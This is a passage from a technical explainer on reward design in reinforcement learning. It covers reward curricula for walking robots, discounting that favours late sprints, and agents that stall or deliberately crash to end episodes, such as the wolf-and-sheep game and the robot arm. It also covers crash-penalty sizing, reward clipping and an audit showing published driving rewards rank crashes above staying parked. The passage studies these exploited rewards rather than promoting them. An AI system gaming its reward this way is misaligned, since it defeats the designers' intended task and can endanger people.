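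The successor study, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, replaces that threshold with a check on whether the task reward has stopped improving. It then phases the penalties in over 200,000 steps instead of all at once. The reward is now a weighted average,

r = (1 − w) r_base + w r_aux,

where r_base covers the task and r_aux the manner of moving. During the first stage w is 0, and afterwards it rises to a target value.

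With equal weights on the two parts, the average task reward across 12 control tasks rose from 0.419 without the curriculum to 0.594 with it. Finger spinning and two-legged running again improved under both algorithms, while reaching for an easy target and walking hardly changed. The cheetah improved only with SAC, since with TD3 it scored 0.46 with or without the curriculum.

The 2026 study also covers four tasks for a simulated robot arm, with penalties for jerk, effort and abrupt changes of action. With a target weight of 0.25, the curriculum raised the average success rate from 62.1% to 97.6%. With a weight of 0.75, the success rate was near zero with or without the curriculum. The curriculum's first stage is the same whatever the target weight, so the arms had very probably learned the tasks before it introduced the penalties, and then lost them. An agent that can do a task but fails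 at it after further training is probably doing what the reward favours. No schedule can fix that, so the remedy is a lower final weight.

The same study gives a clearer example of a reward that favours the wrong policy. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal while keeping to a preferred speed and path and accelerating gently. In one version, the weighting cut the reward for reaching the goal from 10 points to 5, while meeting the driving preferences could earn up to 0.75 points at every step. Seven steps at the maximum were then worth more than reaching the goal. Freitag and colleagues found that optimising the driving preferences alone had become the better policy, and they took the goal reward out of the weighting. They also left out any penalty for collisions, because in their tests it mainly hindered exploration.

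The two studies differ on what the agent needs to carry from the first stage into the second. In the 2024 study, erasing the network at the switch substantially hurt performance, while erasing the stored experience had little effect. In the 2026 study, agents with erased networks were unstable at first but recovered to a similar level, though this test had only two runs per setting. The gradual transition in the 2026 study may explain the difference. A new network can learn much more easily when the penalties start weak and the stored experience is full of successful attempts than when the full penalties apply immediately.

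The exact timing of the switch mattered less in the 2026 study than the threshold had in the 2024 study. Most switching rules gave similar results. Switching after 250,000 steps was too early, but still clearly better than using no curriculum. Neither study used real robots, and the evidence from other work is mixed. Freitag and colleagues mention work by Pathare and colleagues on simulated trucks, in which a three-stage reward curriculum was largely ineffective.

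### Waiting until the last moment

A curriculum can't remove a degenerate policy that the final reward favours, and discounting can create one. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, ANYmal has six seconds to reach a target up to five metres away. The task reward depends only on the robot's position during the last second, so the robot can choose its route and pace. As long as it arrived in time, the robot was meant to use this freedom to move gently and save energy, but it instead waited and then sprinted.

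A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there are 50 time steps per second and the robot has 250 steps to reach the target. A sprint takes 100 steps and incurs a penalty of 1 point per step. Walking steadily for all 250 steps requires 40% of the sprint's speed, so if the penalty is proportional to the square of speed, it is 0.16 points per step. The discount factor is 0.99 per step.

| | Total cost | Discounted cost |
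|---|---|---|
| Sprint at once, then wait at the target | 100 | 63.4 |
| Walk steadily for 250 steps | 40 | 14.7 |
| Wait for 150 steps, then sprint | 100 | 14.0 |

The steady walk uses much less effort than either sprint, but discounting shrinks the late sprint's effort penalty so much that it ends up slightly smaller than the steady walk's. The final reward is the same for all three policies, so the late sprint is the best of them for an agent that maximises the discounted return.

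The remedy was a small penalty for stalling, applied whenever the robot is more than half a metre from the target and moving slower than 0.1 metres per second. In the example, 0.01 points per step of waiting is enough to make the steady walk better than the late sprint. The penalty can be small because it only has to cancel the advantage that discounting creates.

An untrained robot that never gets near the target receives almost no task reward, so the designers also added a temporary exploration reward to get it moving. This reward equals the cosine of the angle between the robot's direction of movement and the direction to the target. It is 1 when the robot heads straight for the target and −1 when it heads straight away. They removed it automatically once the task reward reached half its maximum, so it doesn't affect the finished policy's objective.

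A robot could exploit both terms. The exploration reward depends on direction, not speed, so a robot creeping toward the target earns as much per step as one that runs. If the reward were permanent, it would encourage the robot to dawdle, and on a slope or among obstacles it would also discourage detours. The stalling penalty applies only below a fixed speed, so a robot can avoid it by shuffling along at 0.11 metres per second in any direction. These weaknesses follow from the formulas, and the paper does not report robots exploiting them.

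It does report one loophole in the task reward itself. If the window at the end of the episode is too short, the robot learns to jump or lean toward the target at the last moment. The episode then ends in simulation, but a real robot would crash. A window of one second was long enough to make the robot stop in a stable position.

Rewarding only the final position let the robot cross a gap of 1.2 metres with a 95% success rate, compared with 0.15 metres for one trained in the usual way to follow a commanded speed. Training was less stable, though, and a different random seed could make a run fail. The experiments compare whole task definitions, so they don't show how much of the result depends on the stalling penalty or the exploration reward.

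### Halting in front of an obstacle

A robot that walks well on flat ground may still stop in front of a difficult obstacle. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid 90 centimetres tall to cross stepping stones, narrow beams and boxes while following a commanded speed. On the hardest terrain, a policy trained from scratch tended to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. With the usual reward for tracking the commanded speed, it never crossed.

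The weights in their reward help explain the caution. A robot that has stopped still earns 3.1 points per step if it is upright, faces the right way and doesn't turn when it shouldn't. Matching the commanded speed adds at most 2 more. A fall can end the episode, and the robot loses everything it would have earned by standing still.

The discount factor determines how much risk is worth taking for those 2 points. With a factor of 0.99, 50 steps per second and no reward for speed while halted, walking on is better only if the robot can expect to last more than about three seconds before falling. A robot that already walks well easily lasts that long, but one still learning to cross stepping stones doesn't.

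Chen and colleagues point out that designers often add a reward for getting closer to a goal. Their robot cannot track its position, so they used a speed bonus instead. The robot earns an extra 1.5 points whenever its forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. By the same calculation, walking on is worthwhile with this bonus for a robot expected to last about 1.8 seconds.

The shape of the bonus matters as well as its size. The ordinary tracking reward falls off exponentially with the square of the error, so when the commanded speed is high, a robot may gain very little by going from a halt to a cautious step. The robot receives the full bonus once it reaches 30% of the commanded speed, so crossing carefully earns clearly more than not crossing. It can also slow down to that speed to climb or place its feet without losing the bonus.

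The finished policy crossed stepping stones in 99.9% of 500 simulated trials. Chen and colleagues tested several parts of their system by removing them, but they published no results for a version without the speed bonus. Their before-and-after account of the halting robot is credible, but success rates with and without the bonus would make it stronger.

Chen and colleagues also changed where episodes begin. Later in training, the robot had to learn when to switch from walking to vaulting or climbing, and much of the reward was available only on the far side of an obstacle. A robot that had never crossed had never received that reward. They therefore started some episodes with the robot already beyond the obstacle, where it could collect the reward immediately. This let the robot learn that the far side was valuable before it could get there, without adding another term to the reward.

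### Stalling penalties next to a large collision penalty

Standing still becomes even safer when there are obstacles the robot must not touch. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot to run between obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. Their reward gives undesired collisions a weight of −100. The terms that encourage the robot to move have weights of 60, 60 and 30 for being at the goal with the right heading near the end of the episode, 10 for running fast in roughly the right direction, and −20 for stalling.

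The stalling penalty applies only if the robot is motionless, more than two metres from the goal, and facing more than 105 degrees away from it. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle while facing the goal incurs no stalling penalty and only loses the reward for speed. The "stand" term, despite its weight of −10, encourages the robot to finish in a normal standing posture, and applies within half a metre of the goal during the last second. Most of the incentive to keep moving therefore comes from the rewards for speed and for reaching the goal.

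To see how speed trades off against safety, He and colleagues doubled and halved the speed reward and tested the resulting policies in simulation, with eight obstacles packed more tightly than in most of the training. With the ordinary reward, across the three settings, at most 1.3% of episodes ran out of time, but 15.5% to 26.1% ended in a collision.

They also trained with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight on collisions during training in order to keep them within a limit. The results were quite different:

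| Speed reward, Lagrangian method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 82.5% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Normal | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% |
| Halved | 49.1% | 7.4% | 43.5% |

Halving the normal speed reward prevented fewer than two collisions per hundred episodes and added 30 time-outs, making the robot much less useful and only slightly safer. He and colleagues note that methods of this kind often enforce the safety limit before the policy has learned the task, which hinders exploration. A reward curriculum does the reverse, holding back the penalties until the robot has learned some of the task.

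A time-out doesn't prove that the robot stood still. It may have moved too slowly or become stuck in a dead end, which He and colleagues say can happen among dense obstacles. Their own solution keeps the running policy unchanged and adds a second policy that takes over when a collision seems likely. With the normal speed reward, this reduced collisions from 21.7% to 5.7% of episodes, while time-outs rose from 1.0% to 15.2%. The robot's success rate in reaching the goal rose only from 77.3% to 79.1%, so most of the prevented collisions became time-outs.

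## Agents that collide in order to end the episode

A robot can avoid a collision by stopping in front of an obstacle, but if it loses points while it waits, it can lose fewer by colliding and ending the episode. One well-known case is a wolf-and-sheep game that spread on the Chinese web in 2021. The wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second without a catch. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, the designers trained the wolf for 20,000 iterations and found that it was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to run into a rock because it lost fewer points that way than in a failed chase.

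Whether the rock pays better depends on how long a chase lasts and how often it succeeds. Suppose a chase takes T seconds, successful or not, and the wolf catches a sheep with probability p. The chase is then worth 10p − 0.1T. If the nearest rock is two seconds away, running into it is worth −1.2, so the rock pays better when

p < (T − 12)/100.

A 30-second chase is better for the wolf than hitting the rock only if it succeeds at least 18% of the time, and a 60-second chase has to succeed 48% of the time. Chases shorter than 12 seconds are better than hitting the rock even if they never succeed, and chases longer than 112 seconds are worse even if they always do.

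Some people online blamed the rewards, but one of the designers blamed too little training. With more iterations, the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep. If the rewards stayed the same, running into the rock was only a local optimum, because a wolf that catches a sheep in 20 seconds earns 8 points, more than it gets for hitting the rock. The critics were also partly right, since the time penalty made the rock worth hitting while the wolf was still a poor hunter.

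For the extra training to help, the wolf must also have kept hunting occasionally. Perhaps some games began with a sheep so close that even a clumsy wolf could catch it within a few seconds.

### When ending the episode pays

The same comparison applies to any agent that can end its own episode. Let V be the return it can expect from now on if it continues, and let C be the size of the penalty for a collision that ends the episode. Colliding gives the higher return when

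V < −C.

V rises with the agent's skill, and an alive bonus raises it further. When V is positive, an agent that ends the episode by colliding loses V as well as C, so a collision can greatly reduce its return even if the designer sets C to zero.

### A robot arm that hit a pillar in every episode

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, met the problem while training a simulated robot arm. The arm had 100 steps to bring its gripper within three centimetres of a goal behind two upright pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and without a penalty for coming close to the pillars the arm collapsed to a 100% collision rate. Hao mentions this only in passing and gives no data, but the published reward makes it easy to understand:

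| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | −1 per metre, at every step |
| Time | −0.05 at every step |
| Progress toward the goal | +1 per metre gained |
| Reaching the goal | +5, once |
| Abrupt changes in the size of the movements | −0.03 times the squared change |
| Collision | −0.2 for each step inside a pillar |
| Proximity to a pillar (optional) | Up to −1.5 per step, within 8 centimetres |

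A further penalty for rising above the pillars never came into play, because no trained arm took that route.

Suppose the gripper starts 0.4 metres from the goal, where the penalty is 0.45 points per step. An arm that stays around that distance until the time limit loses 45 points. If it hits a pillar on its third step and the collision penalty is 0.2, it loses at most about 1.55. An untrained arm therefore scores much better by crashing early than by wandering around.

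A competent arm earns an even higher return. In the later runs, where collisions no longer ended the episode, arms trained without the proximity penalty averaged a return of 3.27. If the preliminary runs used the same coefficients, reaching the goal earned more reward than crashing, and the policy had collapsed to a local optimum.

The 5-point bonus makes reaching the goal score higher than crashing early. Hao also trained arms without it, using only the distance, time and collision terms. At least 95% of their attempts reached the goal safely, but their average return was −2.27. If collisions had ended the episode, an early crash would have scored higher, at −1.55, and no amount of training would have fixed that.

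Escaping further penalties may not be the whole explanation. Hao placed the pillars so that a straight line from the start to any goal passes through at least one of them. The distance and progress terms reward the arm for moving toward the goal, and an arm that heads straight there will crash. If the episode ends there, the arm collects no data from beyond the pillar. Hao describes the collapse as a failure to learn, which fits either explanation.

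Hao solved this by making collisions non-terminal. The simulated arm could pass through a pillar, losing 0.2 points for each step inside it, and carry on to the goal. The arm could no longer end the episode by colliding, and it could collect the bonus while its control was still poor. The change also meant that collisions carried only a small penalty, and it only works in simulation, since a real pillar would stop the arm.

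The study's main question was whether an arm can stay clear of pillars whose size it can't observe, and for this the proximity penalty worked well. Trained with pillars 3 centimetres in radius, the arm learned to pass them at a distance of 48 millimetres, compared with 10 millimetres without the penalty. When Hao enlarged the pillars to 5.5 centimetres, the arm trained with the penalty still reached the goal without a collision in 89% of episodes, compared with 10% for the arm trained without it. Its paths were about 19% longer.

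All 30 training runs with the proximity penalty eliminated collisions at the original pillar size, half of them within 15,000 steps. Of the 30 runs without it, 21 did so within the full 150,000 steps. But collisions didn't end the episode in any of these runs, so the results don't show that the proximity penalty would have prevented the original collapse. Under the published coefficients, it would add roughly 2 points to the penalty for an early crash, which is little compared with the 45 points that an arm loses by dithering.

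Doubling the proximity penalty nearly eliminated collisions even with the largest pillars, but three of ten runs then almost never reached the goal. The other seven learned to reach it under the same reward, so those three had probably also settled in a local optimum.

### Why a larger crash penalty is fragile

The obvious remedy is to raise the crash penalty C until crashing no longer scores better than driving on. *Reward Redesign*, the log of a small traffic-simulation project, shows how large C may have to be. Its simulated car lost about 0.5 points per step, or about 2,500 points if it drove to the end of a 5,000-step episode. It lost only 1 point for a crash. Crashing at step 100 therefore saved about 2,450 points, and the car learned to crash early.

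The table shows how large the crash penalty must be to make crashing worse than continuing to drive, for a car that loses 0.5 points per step and would otherwise never crash.

| Steps remaining | No discounting | Discount factor 0.999 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 48 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 316 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 497 | 50 |

Without discounting, the collision penalty has to grow in proportion to the length of the episode. With discounting, it never has to exceed the per-step penalty divided by 1 − γ, but a designer who changes the discount factor, the episode length or the scale of the rewards may have to reset the collision penalty.

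A penalty of that size still isn't enough to deter an agent that would probably crash later anyway, because it receives the penalty C in either case. If it would crash later with probability k, raising C by 1 point improves continuing by only 1 − k points relative to crashing now. On the hazard route in the first section, the novice has an 88% chance of crashing into one of the 20 hazards. With a step penalty of 0.5, attempting the route is better than crashing on the first step only if the collision penalty exceeds about 40, and above about 51, holding in place is better than either.

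The traffic project instead proposed a reward that can't be negative. If J is the cost of a step and J_max is the largest possible cost, the reward is

r = max(J_max − J, 0)/J_max.

A car that crashes gets 0 and loses all the reward it could still have earned, so the effective penalty grows automatically with the length of the episode. According to the log, a safety method that had failed under the old reward worked under the new one.

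The new scale also has a weakness: most of the reward is for staying on the road, and comparatively little depends on driving well. In the log's example with four vehicles, J_max is about 876. A step that lost 0.5 points under the old reward, where the designers had divided J by 100, now earns 0.94, and a perfect step earns 1.

### Counting what happens after a collision

On a real vehicle, many collisions don't have to end the episode. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale racing car on a real track. After a collision, a fixed controller steered the car back to a drivable position and training continued. The reward was the car's speed minus a collision penalty proportional to its speed just before impact.

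Standard algorithms would treat each collision as the end of an episode and assign no value to what follows. For this car V is usually positive, so the error makes a collision look far worse than it is, the opposite of its effect for the wolf. Honda and colleagues call the difference a hidden collision penalty.

Suppose the car earns 0.5 points per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and recovery takes 40 steps, or two seconds. From the moment the car sets off again, driving is worth 50 points in discounted reward. A learner that treats the collision as final subtracts all 50, while the actual loss from the delay is 50(1 − 0.99⁴⁰), or about 17. If recovery takes only 10 steps, the actual loss is about 5, so the learner's error is larger when the controller recovers the car faster. In racing, the fastest line runs close to the walls, so a learner that overestimates the loss from touching them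 will stay too far away.

Honda and colleagues treat the collision and the recovery as one long step, and discount the value of further driving according to how long the recovery took. In simulation and on the real track, their car learned to drive faster than cars trained with conventional updates. The method also includes a technique for stabilising the value estimates, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much the treatment of collisions contributed.

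The traffic project tried something similar, reporting each crash to PPO as a time-out instead of a true ending so that the algorithm would add its own estimate of the future return. In principle this removes the incentive to crash, because the estimate would include the penalties still to come. The project dropped the idea, judging that it added complexity without fixing the incentive. Another difficulty was that no episode continued after a crash, so the algorithm had no data for estimating the return that would have followed. The racing car did keep driving after a collision, so its algorithm could learn from what happened next.

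### Clipping the reward at zero

Software for training walking robots often uses a blunter method, replacing the total reward for a step with zero whenever it is negative. Falling over then can't increase the return, just as with the pendulum's exponentiated rewards. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots, has an option to use only positive rewards, which its *legged robot config* turns on by default.

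Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, use a more careful version to train a single policy for as many as 50 different robots. Apart from a constant factor, their reward is

r = max(r̃, 0) + 0.05c.

Here r̃ combines two rewards for following commands, a small alive bonus, and 19 penalties. The coefficient c rises from 0 to 1 during training as the robots improve, and it also multiplies the penalties and the alive bonus inside r̃.

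Clipping has the drawback of making all negative totals equal. Suppose a robot earns 1 point on a step for following its command and incurs 4 points of penalties. Its reward is clipped to 0. If it halves the penalties, its reward is still 0, so it gets no credit for the improvement. Its reward would also be 0 if it doubled them.

Because the clip applies to each step separately, it also favours short, severe violations over long, mild ones. A robot that earns 1 point and incurs 1 point of penalties on each of four steps finishes with 0. If it incurs all 4 points of penalties on one step instead, it finishes with 3. Without the clip, it would finish with 0 in both cases.

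The coefficient c reduces the first problem by keeping the penalties weak early in training, so even a clumsy robot's total tends to stay above zero, where clipping doesn't remove differences in reward. The second term of the formula lies outside the clip, so once c has risen, a robot still earns slightly more by staying up than by falling, even if the rest of its reward is zero. This term doesn't help the robot distinguish better ways of staying up from worse ones.

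### When a learned reward has the wrong sign

In adversarial imitation learning, the reward comes from a second network, the discriminator, instead of being written by the designer. The discriminator learns to distinguish a demonstrator's actions from the agent's. Let D be its estimate of the probability that an action came from the demonstrator. The agent's reward increases with D. One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and another is log D, which is always negative.

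Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the agent implicitly receives zero reward after an episode ends, so the first formula biases the agent towards surviving and the second towards ending the episode, whatever the discriminator has learned.

An experiment with a simulated one-legged hopper demonstrated this. Its untrained discriminator output D = 0.5 for every input, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without using any demonstrations, the hopper learned to score around 1,000 points, about a third of the demonstrator's score. The bias happened to help because staying upright is much of the task in hopping.

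*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* includes the reverse test, with a constant negative reward in small grid worlds. In an empty room where only the goal ended the episode, the agent reached the goal every time, again without learning from demonstrations. In another world, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red one counted as success. The agent headed for the nearest door.

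A positive reward can also make an agent loop. In an example by Kostrikov and colleagues, the demonstrator moves from a first position to a second and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from the second position to the first and repeat the opening move before going to the goal. Returning earns almost nothing, because the demonstrator never does it, but the agent receives the reward for the opening move twice. With natural logarithms and a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44.

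A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. It still tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions and D is mostly below one half. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents commonly learned to end their episodes early to avoid these penalties. The same formula is the neutral reward that did best in the grid worlds, with success rates of at least 91%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the first concerns tasks where the agent's goal is to survive and the second concerns tasks it has to finish.

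*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* addresses this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of fixing it at zero. Ending an episode can then earn a positive reward if the demonstrator's episodes end at the goal. With this change and a more efficient learning algorithm, a simulated arm quickly learned from human demonstrations to reach for blocks and push them. The arm failed completely, despite 600 demonstrations, when the reward was always positive and the end state was given no value.

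A learned reward for the end state may not distinguish between ways of ending an episode. In the world with four doors, agents trained with this remedy opened the right door in 26% of episodes, compared with 97% for the neutral reward. That test used a modified version of the algorithm and three training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

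## Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

The designers of the wolf and the robot arm noticed the problem only after training, but anyone who knows the formula for a hand-written reward can check for it earlier by comparing the total points for a crash with the total for doing nothing. Knox and colleagues did this for published research on self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including all those they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied 10 of them closely. A collision seemed impossible in one of the ten. For the other nine, they estimated the return when the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, when it stays parked, and when it arrives safely.

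Knox and colleagues assume that anyone affected would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a collision. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| City driving, rewarded for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
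| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving at a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving, rewarded for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The paper prints −516 for the crash in the crowd, but its own formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the rest of its calculation.)

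All nine rewards rank safe arrival first, so a car that never crashes would gain nothing by crashing. Whether a reward ranks crashing above staying parked matters for a car that sometimes crashes. Under the seven failing rewards, a car that crashes halfway through every trip still outscores a parked one, so parking is not the better choice however often the car crashes.

Most of the seven rewards give points for speed or distance at every step but penalise a collision only once. In the second row, a car driving at 60 kilometres per hour earns 60 points every tenth of a second and loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. The motion-planner reward fails instead because it penalises a parked car at every step for missing its target speed, while a car that collides loses only 50 points. By the inequality in the previous section, a car stuck in place would gain by hitting something.

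The racing game has no collision penalty, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. Excluding it leaves six failures out of eight.

The returns also depend on assumptions, such as a one-kilometre route wherever a paper gave too little information. On that route, the speed reward in the second row would need a collision penalty above 17,000 to rank the crash below parking. On a ten-kilometre route, the penalty would have to be about 179,000, because the car collects ten times as much reward before it crashes.

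### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank arriving, staying parked and crashing in the right order and still favor driving that is far too risky. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives an example in which arriving is worth 10 points, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that arrives on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% earns an average of 4 points per trip, more than a parked car.

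The audit measures this tolerance with an indifference point, the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

In the paper's worked example, a crash returns −10, staying parked −5 and arriving +10. If a car that drives arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and parking have equal expected returns when 10p − 10(1 − p) = −5, which gives p = 0.25. Driving therefore has the higher expected return whenever the car arrives more than once for every three crashes.

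To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert p to kilometres per collision. At the indifference point the car completes p/(1 − p) full trips for every crash, and each crash adds half a trip. The distance per collision is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

With a one-kilometre route, the example works out at 0.83 kilometres per collision.

For the two published rewards that passed the first test, p is 0.835 at the intersection and 0.962 in the crowd. The intersection reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six, or less than once every 0.11 kilometres. For the crowd reward, the limit is about one crash in 26 trips, or one every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which they calculated by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported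 crashes by 37 to account for alcohol. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, the crowd reward, would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the human figures cover ordinary roads, while the simulated trips are only 20 or 40 metres long and include an intersection or a crowd. Even so, few people would accept a driver who crashed at one in six intersections, however far apart they were.

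### The dilemma over the size of the penalty

The obvious response is to raise the collision penalty, and the intersection reward shows how far it would have to go. The estimate for drunk teenagers comes to roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision, or 100,000 crossings of 20 metres. If C is the collision penalty, the indifference point is at

p/(1 − p) = (C − 0.9)/1.8,

so demanding 100,000 safe crossings per crash takes a penalty of about 180,000 points, where the published reward charges 10. The table gives the expected return per crossing under both penalties. Staying parked returns −1 in every case.

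| Crash rate | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 crossing in 10 | −0.29 | −18,000 |
| 1 crossing in 1,000 | +0.79 | −179 |
| 1 crossing in 1,000,000 | +0.80 | +0.62 |

With the small penalty, a novice that crashes on one crossing in ten still scores higher by driving than by staying parked, so it keeps practising. But driving would score higher under the same reward even if that novice were on a real road. The large penalty makes staying parked the better choice even for a car that crashes once in a thousand crossings, so it stops practising.

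Knox and colleagues raise the objection to their own test that a learner facing a severe penalty could correctly conclude that its current driving isn't safe enough and get stuck in a local optimum of not moving. But if no amount of training could make its driving safe enough, parking is the best policy, and that seems right for a car on a public road.

Penalties that are too large or too small have caused problems in other work too. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) keeps its penalty for leaving the lane small because a car tends to wait for the episode to run out when the penalty is excessive. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) found that simulated pedestrians reached their destinations reliably with a collision penalty of about 0.05, and less often with a much larger or smaller one. The next section describes CaRL,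 where scaling up training led an agent to stop driving.

A larger penalty doesn't reliably produce more caution. When Hao raised the robot arm's collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, the arm's distance from the pillars increased only somewhat, and not consistently. Reward clipping can also shrink very large penalties. In an example from Knox's lecture, the reward is −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. An algorithm that clips every reward to between −1 and 1 would give the two equal weight.

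Knox and colleagues suggest two solutions. A designer can start training from a policy that already drives well enough to outscore parking under the full penalty. Alternatively, the designer can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value during training, as in the reward curricula for walking robots. The low early penalty is then treated as temporary reward shaping, meaning extra reward that guides learning but isn't part of the task's definition.

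The paper proposes this schedule but doesn't test it. As the penalty rises, the car has to crash less often for crossing to remain better than parking. In the intersection example, at a penalty of 1,000, it has to crash on fewer than about one in 556 crossings. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm that also fades out its shaping rewards by the end of training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists as unresolved how the speed of adaptation relates to the learner's stability.

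### Shaping that leaves the ranking unchanged

One kind of shaping can stay in place permanently. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how close the car is to its destination. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

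where γ is the discount factor. Each step adds the potential of the new state, and the next step subtracts it again. Over an episode of T steps, nearly everything cancels. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the shaping changes the return by only

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends on where the episode starts, which the agent doesn't choose, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of shaping can guarantee that the best policy is preserved.

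Suppose a car's potential is 10 times the fraction of the route it has covered, with no discounting. By the halfway point it has collected 5 points of shaping reward. If it crashes there and the episode ends, the potential drops to zero and the car loses those 5 points. With an ordinary progress reward, the car keeps them, which is largely why the crashes in the audit scored so well. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short. A car that arrives safely also loses all 10 of its points, so the incentive to arrive must come from the original reward.

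Potential-based shaping also prevents a common loophole. Knox's lecture describes an agent on a grid that earns 1 point for each step toward the goal and nothing for other steps, so it can earn points forever by stepping back and forth. If the points come from a potential instead, the agent loses the points it gained from a step forward when it steps back.

Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used reward shaping, and none of the eight discussed a guarantee of this kind or separated the shaping from the true reward. The two papers without shaping were the only ones that passed the crash test. With so few papers this could be chance, but both have simple rewards based mainly on time and collisions. Adding potential-based shaping to the other seven wouldn't have helped, because it preserves the existing ranking even when that ranking is bad.

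This shaping also preserves local optima. If every policy's return shifts by the same amount, the differences between their returns stay the same. A novice on the hazard route still raises its return by attempting the route less often, with or without the shaping. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) shows the same for single actions. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the policy's average from the same state. Shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, so a learner that followed the exact gradient would stay parked.

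In practice, learners work from rough estimates, and shaping can change which actions they try. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that estimate the value of each action, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates. A car whose initial estimates are higher for positions further along the road is more likely to set off, which may be enough to stop it from staying parked.

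This help is unreliable, though, because it depends on the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as its potential, which should be the best possible guidance. With initial estimates of 0 or 0.01, the agent learned quickly. With initial estimates of −1 or 1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. They suggest shifting the potential by a constant to compensate for poor initial estimates, but warn that this can draw the agent toward any state that ends the episode, or away from all of them. In a driving task, those states would include a crash.

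### What the audit can establish, and whether anyone has repeated it

The audit involved no training, so a weak algorithm or a short training run can't explain its results. For the same reason, the results can't show what a trained car will do. A car might learn to drive well under a reward that fails the test, because arriving safely still scores highest, or it might stay parked under a reward that passes.

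The calculation needs a complete description of the task, and only one of the ten papers gave the reward, discount factor, time-step length and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues got the missing details from the other authors. They calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting would probably make the crash look even better from the start of the trip. With a factor of 0.9 and ten steps per second, as in the city-driving reward for speed, a penalty 2.2 seconds away counts for only a tenth of its size.

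The correspondence also suggests that the collision penalties were so low because teams tuned their rewards by trial and error. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward this way until the car drove satisfactorily, and a team whose car stayed parked would have had good reason to lower the penalty. Knox and colleagues observe that low collision penalties partly made up for the difficulty of exploration.

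No later study seems to have repeated the count on newer papers. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way of validating driving rewards apart from the checks by Knox and colleagues, and considered at least one of them, looking for unintended incentives, impractical to do by hand in a task as complex as driving. The crash test itself takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and some newer rewards give mixed results:

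- The 2022 reward with the small lane penalty charges 200 points for a collision. A car driving at the target speed of 8 metres per second can earn about 7.9 points per step, so it makes up for the collision in 26 steps. On all but the shortest trips, a crash halfway outscores staying parked.
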